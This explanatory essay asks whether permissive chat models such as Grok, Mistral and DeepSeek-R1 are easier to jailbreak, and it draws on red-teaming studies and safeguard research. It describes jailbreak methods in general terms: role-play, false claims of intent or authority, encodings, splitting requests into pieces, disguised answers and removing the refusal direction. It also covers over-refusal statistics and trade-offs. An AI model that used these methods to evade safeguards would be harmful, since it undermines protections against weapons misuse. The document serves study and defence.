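# Permissive chat models and jailbreaks: does refusing less make a model easier to break?

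## Refusal policies, safeguards and the question permissive models raise

A chat model is a language model that its developer has trained to hold a conversation and follow instructions. Most developers also train their chat models to decline certain requests, such as requests for help building a weapon, but they differ on how much to forbid. Some, including Elon Musk's xAI and the French company Mistral, have released models that decline comparatively little, and have said that this was intentional. Testers who try to trick chat models into giving harmful answers have found some of these models easy to trick. This may be because refusing less makes a model easier to break, but the usual tests do not always distinguish a model that has few prohibitions, which may not be a fault, from one that enforces its prohibitions badly.

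A refusal policy is the developer's rule about which requests the model should decline. A permissive model has a refusal policy that its developer has deliberately kept narrow. Safeguards are the technical means of enforcing the policy, whether it is narrow or broad.

### From written policy to refusal

A language model that has only been pretrained on internet text has no refusal policy. In *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem*, Kim, Kotha and Raghunathan (2024) expect such a model to give unsafe answers. However, xAI reports in its *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) that general training after pretraining already leaves its models inclined to refuse malicious requests, even without safety data. Developers who want dependable refusals add substantial safeguards beyond this training.

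Developers start by writing down how they want their models to behave. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, publishes its rules as the Model Spec. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls it "an interface, not an implementation", meaning that it describes the behaviour OpenAI wants but not how to produce it. Users and business customers can override the Model Spec's defaults but not its hard rules. A request for help with a bomb falls under a hard rule. The policy against abusive language is a default, so a user who asks for a roast should generally get one. OpenAI says its models do not fully follow the Model Spec. Training lags behind new versions of the rules and sometimes accidentally teaches the wrong behaviour. It also cannot cover every situation, and a model can give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons, then behave differently in a new situation.

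Safety training teaches a model its refusal policy. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) describes two stages of this training. The model first learned to imitate worked examples that reason through the refusal policy before answering. It then went through reinforcement learning, in which the model tries its own answers and a reward signal strengthens the good ones. xAI used harmless requests as well as harmful ones in the second stage, because a model rewarded only for refusing will learn to refuse everything. The company also used the model to generate attacks for the training.

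The next layer is the system prompt, a block of instructions that the model receives before the user's first message. It can restate the refusal policy in every conversation. When xAI (2025) put the policy into the system prompt of its coding model Grok Code Fast 1, the model reasoned over it explicitly and refused far more harmful requests. A developer can rewrite a system prompt in an afternoon without retraining the model, so this layer is the easiest to improve, but also the easiest to subvert. xAI found that as Grok 4.20 got better at following system prompts, it also became more vulnerable to those that encouraged misuse.

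An input filter is a separate model that screens requests before the chat model answers, and an output filter screens the answer before it reaches the user. xAI uses filters that screen for a narrow list of biological and chemical topics and return a brief refusal. Such a filter typically produces a score, and someone has to choose the threshold at which it blocks. A lower threshold stops more attacks but also blocks more innocent questions. Mistral lets the businesses that use its models choose the threshold for each category, according to its guide *Moderation & Guardrailing*.

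Monitors watch the system while people use it. Some read a model's reasoning before the answer is sent, according to the research nonprofit FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). Others check answers afterward. For example, xAI tracks Grok's public posts on the social network X and responds to problems as they appear.

These layers rarely cover the same products and topics. The *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) from SpaceXAI, the name under which xAI now trades, describes safety training and system prompts as general measures but mentions runtime filters only for "some deployment surfaces". At the end of 2025 xAI had specific filters for biology and chemistry but still relied on its basic refusal policy for cyberattacks. A test of "Grok" is therefore a test of one version, through one channel, on one set of topics. Coverage varies even more for models that anyone can download,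 because they come with only their safety training, and the person who runs the model decides whether to add a system prompt or a filter.

### A rule against the word "purple"

Suppose a developer decides that its chat model must never write the word "purple". That decision is a refusal policy. Whether the model follows it when a user asks what color red and blue make depends on the model's safeguards.

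Kim and colleagues ran this experiment on three small chat models with downloadable weights, writing questions likely to draw out the word "purple". Before fine-tuning, the models avoided the word in only 11 to 15 percent of their answers. After fine-tuning, which here meant further training on pairs of good and bad answers, all three avoided it every time on questions they had not seen before. One explained that red and blue give "a color that is intermediate between the two".

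The researchers then used an algorithm to search for strings of text that, when added to a question, would make the model say "purple". With those strings added, the fine-tuned models avoided the word at most 3.5 percent of the time. After training on examples of the attack, the models withstood all new strings of the same sort. But when the researchers ran the search again on the retrained models, the defence worked only 0 to 8.7 percent of the time. Filtering the input also failed, but filtering the output worked because a computer can easily detect a six-letter word.

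These results call for caution because the attackers could see the models' internals, the models were small even for 2024, and no developer can detect dangerous chemistry by matching letters. Safeguards have also improved. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports that two of the four leading models FAR.AI tested in July 2026 withstood every attack. Two findings still carry over. Perfect behaviour on plain questions did not predict behaviour under attack, and the models did not reliably follow the policy even though it could hardly have been narrower or clearer.

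### What the tests count

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model so that it answers a request its safeguards should have stopped. It can fit into a single message or build up over several. If the policy allows a request, getting an answer to it is not a jailbreak, even if an outsider dislikes the answer.

Testers usually work from a benchmark, a fixed list of requests that its makers consider harmful. The attack success rate is the share of those requests that the model answers under attack. No-attack compliance is the share it answers when a tester asks directly. Neither figure depends on what the developer wanted the model to refuse. The breach rate does, because it is the share of requests forbidden by the developer's own policy that the model answers under attack.

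The purple rule shows how much these can differ. In a hypothetical benchmark of 100 questions about colours, 20 call for the word "purple". One developer forbids only "purple", and a stricter one forbids every colour word. Each model answers every question its policy allows and, when attacked, a quarter of the questions its policy forbids.

| | Forbids only "purple" | Forbids every colour word |
|---|---|---|
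| Questions the policy forbids | 20 | 100 |
| No-attack compliance | 80% | 0% |
| Attack success rate | 85% | 25% |
| Breach rate | 25% | 25% |

The safeguards are equally effective in both columns, but anyone who saw only the attack success rates would think the first model far weaker. These figures are invented, and real permissive models may well have higher breach rates too. Finding out requires measuring breach rates as well as attack success rates.

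The opposite error is over-refusal, which means declining a request that the policy allows. A developer can drive every figure in the table to zero by accepting enough over-refusal. As Kim and colleagues put it, a system that always outputs "I don't know" is perfectly safe and useless. This is why SpaceXAI, for example, reports both how often Grok 4.6 refuses harmless requests in its cybersecurity test and how often it complies with harmful and dual-use ones. A dual-use request is one whose answer could serve a legitimate or a harmful purpose, such as a question about how a known software flaw works. Whether the model should answer such a request is a policy decision that engineering can't settle, and developers with equally good safeguards can reasonably disagree about it.

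### Why some developers refuse less

Over-refusal is the most common complaint, and companies that are far from permissive have taken it up too. In OpenAI's example, a user wants a business plan for a tobacco company, and the model should write it. A reply that first demands an ethical justification for selling tobacco violates the Model Spec, even though it refuses nothing outright and many people would sympathise with it.

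A second motive is broadly political. In *Announcing Grok* (2023), xAI promised answers to "spicy questions that are rejected by most other AI systems" and tools for people of all political views, subject to the law. OpenAI has moved some way in the same direction. In an update to its Model Spec, it committed itself to the freedom to explore and debate with AI "without arbitrary restrictions", while keeping guardrails against real harm. It later argued that a company that trained models to obey or disobey according to its own idea of the social good would end up adjudicating morality on a very broad scale. That argument is compatible with a long list of hard rules, but it rules out refusing requests merely because they are distasteful.

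Mistral's reason is different and has more to do with who its customers are. In Sifted's *It is up to developers — not builders — to make AI safe* (2023), co-founder Arthur Mensch compared the company's models to a programming language, which people can also use to write malware, and argued that whoever builds the application should answer for its safety. Mistral's first model had recently drawn criticism for answering requests that rival chatbots refused. "It was not a mistake," Mensch told the audience. The company still makes a similar argument. In *Introducing Shieldstral* (2026), which presents a filter whose rules the customer writes in plain language, Mistral points out that the same content can be fine in a tool for cybersecurity research and harmful on a mental-health platform.

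This argument has some merit, because a supplier that sells to both businesses cannot write one list that suits them. But it works only if the customer knows that the job is theirs. The researcher Paul Röttger complained to 404 Media about that first release because Mistral's announcement had not mentioned safety. He argued that if the company wanted to share an unmoderated model, it should have said so explicitly from the start. The lack of a stated policy also affects measurement, because an outsider cannot tell whether the developer meant to allow an answer.

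### An accidental experiment

Permissive models look like a natural experiment, in which the world varies something that researchers could not easily vary themselves. xAI and Mistral narrowed their refusal policies for political and commercial reasons, not to test the effect on security. If their models are easier to jailbreak than stricter ones, even for requests that the developer still forbids, the narrow policy is an obvious possible cause.

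Three model families come up often in this argument. One is Grok, which xAI began in 2023 as a chatbot with a "rebellious streak" before becoming part of SpaceX (Deutscher, 2026, *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades*). The permissive label may fit Grok less well than it did, since SpaceXAI advertises its "best-calibrated safeguards to date" in *Introducing Grok 4.7* (2026).

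Mistral, a Paris company, released its first model in 2023 with no moderation mechanism. Many of its models are free to download, and it now sells moderation as an option that customers switch on.

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, which works through a problem in writing before it answers. It came to be grouped with permissive models when researchers from Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania got harmful answers with all 50 of their jailbreak prompts. Dyos (2025) brought this result to a wider public in *Researchers say they had a '100% attack success rate' on jailbreak attempts*.

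xAI and Mistral have both stated a permissive stance, xAI when it launched Grok and Mistral after its first model had drawn criticism. DeepSeek-R1, the third case, does not obviously belong with them. It was included because of a test score, so citing that score as evidence of what permissive policies do would be circular.

The effects of a refusal policy are hard to separate from those of the safeguards that enforce it, because the same people decide both. A company that cares little about refusals may write a minimal policy and also spend little on enforcing it. Mistral's first model had a minimal policy and no moderation, so its failures could have come from either or both. A cleaner comparison would change only the policy and hold the safeguards fixed, or the reverse.

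There are three views of what the test results mean, and more than one could be true of the same model. The first is that the refusal policy causes the weakness, because a model that has learned to refuse less is easier to persuade, even on the few requests its developer forbids. The second is that weak safeguards cause it, and that a developer that invested in them could enforce a narrow policy as firmly as a broad one. The third is that much of the apparent weakness comes from how it is measured, because an attack success rate counts answers the developer meant to allow as successful attacks.

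## The view that a permissive policy itself makes a model easier to jailbreak

Suppose a developer stops forbidding crude jokes, conspiracy theories and explicit fiction but keeps its rule against helping people build bombs. On the view that permissiveness itself causes weakness, the model will now be easier to jailbreak into helping someone build a bomb.

The argument is that safety training gives a chat model a general tendency to refuse requests that resemble the ones it learned to refuse, rather than a list of rules to look up. Training the model to answer more borderline requests would then weaken that tendency everywhere, including where the developer still wants refusals. This would make jailbreaking easier, because many jailbreaks disguise a forbidden request as a permitted one, and the more a model permits, the less disguise the request needs.

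This view depends mostly on the claim that a model's refusals on different topics are linked. If a developer could stop a model from refusing one topic without changing its behaviour on any other, a narrow refusal policy would be no harder to enforce than a broad one.

Few people defend the whole argument, so the strongest case for it has to be put together from several sources. The software developer Simon Willison came close to making it in *Grok 4* (2025), which he wrote after Grok began posting antisemitic tropes following a change to its system prompt. He quoted another developer, Ian Bicking, who doubted that the prompt could explain the episode, since a small change to the prompt could not push other models that far. Willison added that even if the change was responsible, its effect pointed to "a much looser approach to model safety" at xAI. But a looser approach could mean a narrow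 policy, weak safeguards or both. In *AI Safety Can Be Lied To*, Brinsa (2026) argues that safeguards fail because they depend on what users say about themselves, but he makes this complaint about the leading chatbots in general. Researchers who study how models work internally have found that different kinds of refusal share some mechanisms, but they mostly don't discuss policy.

### Refusal as a threshold

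The simplest reason to expect refusals to vary together comes from signal detection theory, which describes how an observer decides whether a signal is present. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) explains that the observer reports a signal whenever the evidence exceeds a threshold. Performance therefore depends on how much the evidence for signals differs from the evidence for noise, and on where the observer sets the threshold.

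To apply this to refusal, suppose a model scores every request for how harmful it looks and refuses anything that scores above a threshold *t*. Harmless requests score 0 on average and harmful ones score 4, and both sets of scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The model refuses 1 − Φ(*t*) of the harmless requests and answers Φ(*t* − 4) of the harmful ones, where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve below *x*. If an attack disguises each harmful request well enough to lower its score by 2, the model answers Φ(*t* − 2) of the disguised requests.

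| Average score of harmful requests | Threshold | Over-refusal | No-attack compliance | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.5 (stricter) | 6.7% | 0.6% | 31% |
| 4 | 2.5 (more permissive) | 0.6% | 6.7% | 69% |
| 6 | 1.5 (stricter) | 6.7% | under 0.01% | 0.6% |
| 6 | 2.5 (more permissive) | 0.6% | 0.02% | 6.7% |

These numbers are illustrative, and no real model has such tidy scores. When harmful requests have an average score of 4, the two thresholds mirror each other on plain requests, and a developer could reasonably choose either. Compared with the stricter threshold, the permissive one raises the share of harmful requests answered by about six percentage points on plain requests but by 38 under attack, because the attack moves the harmful scores into the range where the threshold's position matters most. A developer that tested only plain requests would badly underestimate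 this increase.

The lower half of the table shows the main objection. If the permissive model gets better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, so that harmful requests average 6, the same attack succeeds only 6.7 percent of the time, far less often than against the stricter model with poorer separation. Permissiveness still increases the risk, since the attack would succeed only 0.6 percent of the time against a stricter model with equally good separation. But someone comparing two companies' models would learn little from their thresholds without also knowing how well each model separates the two kinds of request.

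Real models behave somewhat like this. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, estimated the threshold and the separation for 13 models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. They used the same requests throughout and changed only the system prompt. Every model refused more readily when the prompt prioritized refusing unsafe requests than when it prioritized answering. The prompts had a smaller and less consistent effect on how well the models distinguished unsafe requests from safe ones. More detailed instructions, including a default rule for uncertain cases, also made the models refuse more without reliably helping them tell unsafe requests from safe ones.

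This supports the idea that a developer who asks for more helpfulness raises the model's threshold for all requests. But the shift was modest. The average threshold was a quarter of a standard deviation higher under the prompts that favoured answering than under those that favoured refusing, compared with a full standard deviation in the table. Average separation was about 2.4, well below the table's 4. By the same arithmetic, a model with these average values would refuse about 82 percent of unsafe requests under the stricter prompt and 74 percent under the looser one. An attack that halved its separation would succeed 62 percent of the time under the stricter prompt and 71 percent under the looser one. The nine-point increase matters, but the 62 percent success rate under the stricter prompt is a bigger problem.

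Gupta and Tanwisuth ran no jailbreaks, so the attack in that calculation is hypothetical. They also gave the three most advanced models only 28 to 30 requests each. A small language model sorted the answers into categories, and a human who checked 105 of them agreed with the final labels 69 percent of the time. The analysis counted a clarifying question or a safe partial answer as a failure to refuse, which may make the models look worse at telling requests apart than they are. The differences between models are harder to attribute to these limitations. The choice of model affected both the threshold and the separation far more than the choice of prompt did, so training evidently changes both much more than a system prompt does.

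The effect of a looser threshold also depends on the kind of request. *Reading, Not Manipulating* (2026) tested a detector that uses internal signals from models that handle both images and text. Raising the detector's threshold reduced false refusals and let more unsafe requests through, as the theory predicts. Most types of unsafe request remained fairly easy to separate from safe ones across a range of thresholds, but the trade-off was much sharper for one difficult type. A permissive policy may therefore let through only a few more blatant requests but many more ambiguous ones, including blatant requests disguised well enough to seem ambiguous.

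A developer can also partly escape the trade-off. *TERM* (2026) presents a defence that works while the model is running and compares it with seven others of that kind on three models. On all three, it blocked the largest share of attacks on average and refused the fewest harmless requests. Moving a threshold cannot produce both gains, so in the table's terms this defence must have improved the separation. The people who built the defence also made the comparison and had an incentive to make it look good, but the result does show that stricter enforcement need not mean more refusals.

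The threshold argument's weakest point is its assumption that one threshold governs every topic. Gupta and Tanwisuth's prompts set general priorities, such as answering where possible or refusing when unsure, whereas a narrow policy permits some topics and forbids others. In principle, a developer could teach its model to score crude jokes 0 without changing the threshold or the score for bomb-making. The model would then allow crude jokes without becoming easier to jailbreak on bomb-making.

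The refusal threshold can still move for reasons that aren't part of any policy. *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that a blank image can shift it in models that accept pictures. If something so irrelevant can change how readily a model refuses, training on thousands of permissive answers probably affects more than the topics the developer had in mind.

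### Rules that depend on stated intent

A permissive developer still has to say what it forbids. One natural choice is to refuse only when the user clearly intends harm, which is roughly how xAI words its policy for Grok. The model can then answer novelists, researchers and curious people. But the evidence of intent comes from the user, who can disguise it.

If a user asks how thieves open a particular car without its key, a rule about content would forbid the answer to everyone, so a thief would gain nothing by lying about his reasons. A rule about intent would allow the answer to a locksmith, a worried owner and any thief who claims to be one of them. Brinsa says that a safeguard of this kind "reads a signal the attacker writes". In the threshold model, this means the harm score depends heavily on words that the attacker can easily change. Having the model ask about unclear intent does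 not help much, since a thief can lie in reply.

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits and investigates for Congress, covertly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok in the spring and published the results in November in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Investigators randomly assigned two of the chatbots to each of two scenarios, an attack with an explosive device and an attack on the electrical grid. Each of the four took less than 12 hours to produce information that GAO considered sufficient to plan and carry out an attack. GAO checked the information through research, surveillance and interviews with experts.

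The investigators met some resistance in every case, such as a refusal, the removal of information or the suspension of an account, but they always got around it with what GAO calls "common" techniques. According to Brinsa, they posed as ordinary people with limited knowledge of AI and began with prewritten prompts drawn from government, nonprofit and academic sources. Those prompts failed on all four chatbots. The investigators then improvised, basing each message on the chatbot's last answer, and this worked on all four.

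GAO did not publish its techniques, so outsiders cannot tell how many relied on false claims about intent. Anthropic's response suggests that some did. The company wrote that it could not verify GAO's findings but does not dispute that a determined tester can get harmful content by misrepresenting the purpose of a request (Mascaro, 2026, *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks*). GAO gave a more general explanation in an earlier briefing, writing that generative AI "cannot easily distinguish harmless requests from malicious instructions or use".

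But lying about intent also worked on the strict models in these tests, and it should have worked much less well on them if permissiveness were the weakness. OpenAI has a hard rule that covers help with bombs, yet ChatGPT gave the investigators an attack plan for one scenario or the other. A likely reason is that every developer relies on intent to some extent, because much of what an attacker needs also has ordinary uses and no company wants a chatbot that refuses to discuss public events, maps or hardware shops. GAO notes that the information was not new, but that the chatbots combined it into viable plans within hours. By Brinsa's account, OpenAI examined 325 of ChatGPT's responses and judged that three fell short of its current policy. If that count is right, OpenAI found about 99 percent of the responses acceptable individually, even though the investigators had obtained a plan.

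This reply is limited because a test that every model fails cannot show which one is weakest. GAO labelled the chatbots A to D without identifying them, and investigators ran the experiment only once with each (ABC News, *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards*, 2026). The two scenarios may also have differed in difficulty. GAO's description of "less than 12 hours" would cover both a chatbot that complied after one hour and one that complied after eleven, and GAO warned that the time could vary with the topic and the user's experience. Google objected that the investigators had used earlier models, and all four companies say they have improved their models and safeguards since. The tests show that strictness did not prevent this kind of persuasion in spring 2026, but they do not show whether it made persuasion slower or more difficult.

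Other testers have found that models can differ a good deal in how easily people persuade them to give harmful answers. When the news site Cybernews tested an older generation of chatbots, softer or coded language consistently got past safeguards, according to TechRadar's *Can top AI tools be bullied into malicious work?*. Gemini Pro 2.5 frequently gave unsafe answers to thinly disguised requests. ChatGPT often complied in part, presenting the answer as sociological explanation, while two Claude models refused most harmful prompts but still had weaknesses. Google is not usually counted among the permissive developers, so Gemini's poor result suggests that something other than a permissive policy was responsible.

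The definition of a jailbreak also weakens the argument from intent. If the policy forbids only requests that show clear harmful intent, a model that accepts a plausible innocent reason has followed its policy, even if its answer helps the thief get into the car. The lie is a jailbreak only if the policy forbids the answer whatever the stated reason, or if the user has revealed enough for the model to detect the lie. Much of the argument therefore shows that permissive models are easier to *misuse*, not that they are easier to jailbreak. Ease of misuse may matter more to the public, but better enforcement of the same policy would not fix it.

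### A shared feature for refusal

The remaining argument is about a language model's activations, the long lists of numbers it computes internally as it processes text. Researchers can look for a direction in these activations, a pattern that is stronger for some inputs than for others, and then strengthen or remove it to see how the model's behaviour changes.

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found a direction in a model's activations that seemed to control refusal. They computed it by averaging the activations separately for harmful and harmless instructions and subtracting one average from the other. Before any changes, the chat models they studied refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions. When the researchers removed the direction, the models largely lost the ability to refuse, and when they added it, the models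 began refusing harmless instructions too.

This gave the view that permissive policies make models easier to jailbreak a mechanism. If one feature produces every refusal, training that suppresses it for requests for crude jokes could also suppress it for requests for bomb instructions. The single threshold assumed in the arithmetic above would then correspond to something real in the model.

*Minionese* (2026) summarises two later studies, both from 2025, that complicate this account. In one, Wollschläger and colleagues identified families of directions that can each control refusal. In the other, Zhao and colleagues separated a direction that represents harmfulness from one that represents refusal. A jailbreak can therefore stop a model from refusing a request that the model still represents as harmful.

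Because harmfulness and refusal are separate, an attack may succeed without making a request look less harmful, which the threshold argument assumed it had to do. *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models* (Kumar and Ahuja, 2026) cites a 2023 finding by Zou and colleagues that in 90 percent of successful jailbreaks the model still accurately represented the request as harmful. The arithmetic still holds if an attack raises the threshold instead, since raising it by 2 has the same effect in the table as lowering the scores by 2. But if an attack stopped the model's recognition of harm from leading to refusal, the threshold would be irrelevant, and a strict model would be no harder to break than a permissive one.

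*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing the shared-feature argument. The researchers studied Qwen, Llama 3 and Gemma 2, and derived a direction from each of 11 sets of prompts. Some prompts asked for hate speech or help with crime. Others were too vague to answer or asked for something the model could not do, and one set consisted of harmless questions that tend to provoke mistaken refusals. The directions differed considerably, but strengthening nearly any of them had much the same effect. Refusals of harmful and harmless requests rose together until the models refused almost everything, which the researchers compare to turning a single control knob.

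Removing the directions gave less uniform results. The direction derived from mistaken refusals is the most relevant, because a permissive developer presumably wants to get rid of them. The researchers removed this direction and counted how many harmful prompts the model stopped refusing.

| Direction removed | Qwen | Llama 3 | Gemma 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Derived from mistaken refusals of harmless questions | 73.5% | 32.9% | 4.0% |
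| Derived from a mixture of all 11 sets | 87.1% | 69.5% | 81.1% |

Removing mistaken refusals in this way would also remove most of the justified ones in Qwen, but almost none in Gemma 2. The mixed direction disabled most refusals in all three models, so Joad and colleagues conclude that different kinds of refusal share a substantial common core. But refusal of borderline requests is tied more closely to refusal of harmful ones in some models than in others, so the view that a permissive policy makes a model easier to jailbreak fits Qwen quite well and Gemma 2 badly.

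All three models are fairly old and small, with roughly seven to nine billion parameters, and Joad and colleagues make no claim about much larger ones. Removing a direction from every layer of a model is also far cruder than training, which can adjust millions of parameters using examples of what to answer and what to refuse. A fairer test would train two copies of the same model, one to answer more borderline requests than the other, and then try to jailbreak both on topics that both are still trained to refuse.

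There is some reason to think that careless training would weaken refusal generally. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention*, found that models' internal activations did not effectively separate harmless requests that the models wrongly refused from malicious ones. A developer that simply rewarded answers to the harmless requests might therefore make the model more willing to answer malicious ones too. The researchers' method intervenes on those activations, and they report that it balances safety and over-refusal better than existing methods.

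Jailbreaks may not all exploit the shared core, either. Kumar and Ahuja looked for the smallest set of internal changes that would restore refusal for each successful jailbreak they studied. In a Llama chat model, this took six changes on average, spread over particular concepts and particular words in the request. Kumar and Ahuja cite earlier findings that different jailbreak strategies get around refusal by different routes, and that different categories of harm may depend on different concepts. If so, a permissive policy could leave a model more exposed to some attacks and make no difference to others.

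Developers can also reduce refusals in different ways. Joad and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Minji Kim and Hyounghun Kim, who trained models on the reasons for a refusal instead of stock apologies. The models rejected fewer harmless requests and remained as safe as before. A model that has learned why it should refuse to help with a bomb is less likely to refuse a crude joke as well, so its developer can permit the joke with less risk of weakening the refusal to help with bombs.

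## The view that weak safeguards are to blame

On the view that weak safeguards are to blame, a model's resistance to jailbreaks depends on how much work its developer has put into enforcing its prohibitions, and depends little on how many there are. If a developer can train away mistaken refusals and keep the justified ones, a model with few prohibitions can still be hard to jailbreak.

If weak safeguards are to blame, models that refuse the same plain requests may still differ widely in how well they resist jailbreaks. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), from an industry consortium that develops shared tests, treats safety on plain requests and resistance to jailbreaks as related but separate properties.

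### Four models that refuse the same requests

FAR.AI's July 2026 comparison of four leading models is the best evidence for this view. The technical report, *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), describes tests using 360 requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear, explosive and cyber attacks. The researchers first sent each request plainly, ten times per model, and counted it as answered if any of the ten replies gave real help. Claude Fable 5 answered none, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro answered one each, and Grok 4.5 answered 15. The researchers also asked the models whether each request was harmful, and the only "no" was a single answer from Grok. The four refusal policies were therefore nearly the same on these subjects.

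The researchers then made 1,000 attacks by randomly combining 67 components, including role-play, false claims of authority and text encodings. An experienced tester chose another 500 combinations. The researchers found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. They found hundreds each for Gemini and Grok, and the first cost under $300 to find. The automated grader missed about a quarter of the successes in a sample that people checked, so the true numbers are probably higher. Gemini's result, like its poor showing in the Cybernews test, is hard to blame on a permissive policy.

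A cybersecurity test by SpaceXAI supports the same conclusion. GPT-5.6 Sol complied with 35.7 percent of the test's harmful and dual-use requests, while Grok 4.5 complied with only 7.8 percent. Neither refused any harmless requests. Yet FAR.AI found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks in Grok 4.5 and none in GPT-5.6 Sol, so the model that allowed more was also much harder to break. SpaceXAI wrote the test and decided which requests a model should refuse, so the test is a poor basis for ranking the two companies' policies. But any bias probably favours Grok, which makes the contrast with FAR.AI's result more striking.

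### What the Minimal Standard requires

FAR.AI argues that better engineering would have prevented these failures, and that security is now a choice rather than a limit of technology. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, every weakness FAR.AI found belongs to a known class of attack, and other developers already run defences against each class in their public products.

FAR.AI's Minimal Standard for Safeguards turns this argument into a requirement. It specifies a set of common jailbreak techniques and ways of combining them. A developer meets the standard if no known or easily discovered attack of these kinds can reliably get usable help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks. The standard leaves the choice of safeguards to the developer, but Timm and colleagues recommend several:

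- monitors that read the model's reasoning or its internal activations
- separate filters on requests and answers, which also consider the earlier conversation
- training that teaches the model to put the developer's instructions above the user's
- tests that combine several jailbreak techniques

A model that is very permissive about jokes, politics and fiction could pass, because the standard covers only weapons and cyberattacks. A model that refused every question about chemistry could also pass, because the standard sets no limit on over-refusal. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a proposal from the Centre for the Governance of AI, would also have companies report how often their safeguards block harmless prompts.

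Another reason passing is a modest achievement is that version 1.0 excludes attacks that adapt to the model's replies. These attacks take more resources but often work better against strong defences. FAR.AI's chief executive, Adam Gleave, says in *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, that his team can still find universal jailbreaks in the best-defended models, though this takes weeks.

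FAR.AI inferred from other models that the missing defences would have worked. It did not add them to Grok or Gemini and repeat the attacks. Some indirect evidence supports this inference. Timm and colleagues recorded how often each company's system blocked the plain requests before the chat model generated anything, which roughly indicates where the company had placed filters. The table averages the results from their two equal sets of requests and marks the subjects on which they found universal jailbreaks.

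| Subject | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Grok 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological | 100% | 90% | 99% | 82% |
| Cyber | 100% | 88% | 0% (broken) | 0% (broken) |
| Chemical | 100% | 1% | 1% (broken) | 39% (broken) |
| Radiological and nuclear | 100% | 11% | 0% (broken) | 6% (broken) |
| Explosives | 100% | 8% | 0% (broken) | 0% (broken) |

Gemini and Grok resisted jailbreaks only on biology, the one subject where filters blocked most of the plain requests sent to them. Blocking 39 percent of the chemical requests was not enough to protect Grok. But GPT-5.6 Sol also resisted jailbreaks on chemistry and explosives, where its filters blocked few plain requests. Something else must have protected it there, perhaps its training or a check on its answers.

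### Classifiers that guard a few subjects

Safety training on one subject can also change how a chat model responds to others, but a separate filter can avoid this. The developer trains the filter's model, called a classifier, only on the few subjects it needs to block, and does not change the chat model. The filter lets a request for a crude joke through. If a request for a nerve agent gets past the chat model's own training, the classifier can still stop the answer.

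Anthropic, the company behind Claude, has published the most detail about this method. Its researchers write a "constitution", a set of rules for what the classifier should block and allow, and use it to generate artificial training examples. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes the first version, which had one classifier for requests and another for answers. Anthropic reported that the two classifiers cut the success rate of a large set of synthetic jailbreaks from 86 percent to 4.4 percent. They also raised the refusal rate on 5,000 real conversations by 0.38 percentage points and the computation needed to run the model by 23.7 percent.

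*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how attackers later got around this design. Some split a harmful request into pieces that each looked harmless. Others got the model to disguise its answer, which could then look harmless to a classifier that checked only the answer. Anthropic's researchers responded with a single classifier that checks the answer together with the request. This worked better but cost 50% more to run.

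To reduce computation, they first run a lightweight check that passes only suspicious conversations to the more compute-intensive classifier. In the latest system they describe, this check is a linear probe, a simple formula applied to the chat model's activations. The chat model has already computed these activations, so the probe adds almost no computation. It sends about 5.5 percent of traffic to the second classifier, and the system then combines the two scores.

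Testers tried to make each system answer eight forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The researchers counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of the questions, each at least half as detailed as the answer from a model with no safeguards.

| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Real requests refused | Added computing cost (first design = 100) |
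|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and answer classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% | 100 |
| One classifier for both | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Cheap check, then full classifier | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% | 28 |
| Linear probe, then full classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The cost clearly fell, but the gain in security is less certain because so few vulnerabilities were found. At the first design's rate, 198,000 attempts would turn up about 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, and one or none about 12 percent of the time by chance. The questions and the testers' rewards also changed between rounds. The stronger evidence is that four attacks on the first design got answers to all eight questions, while testers found no such attack on the system with the probe in about 1,700 hours. They found none on the previous system either, but experts outside the bounty programme did, using automated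 tools and considerable effort.

Cunningham and colleagues compare their latest system's refusal rate, 0.05 percent, with the 0.38 percent of the 2025 system. That comparison overstates the improvement, since their rebuilt version of the old system refused only 0.073 percent of real requests. Still, a developer that dislikes refusals could accept a rate of one request in 2,000 and leave the rest of its policy as permissive as it likes.

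### The cost of a wide margin

Classifiers can also be very broad. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company deliberately blocked almost all biology questions when it launched Fable 5 in June 2026. Anthropic judged that the model could give serious help to someone developing a biological weapon, and did not want to delay the release while it refined the classifier. The classifier therefore had a safety margin, meaning that it also blocked requests that were very likely harmless.

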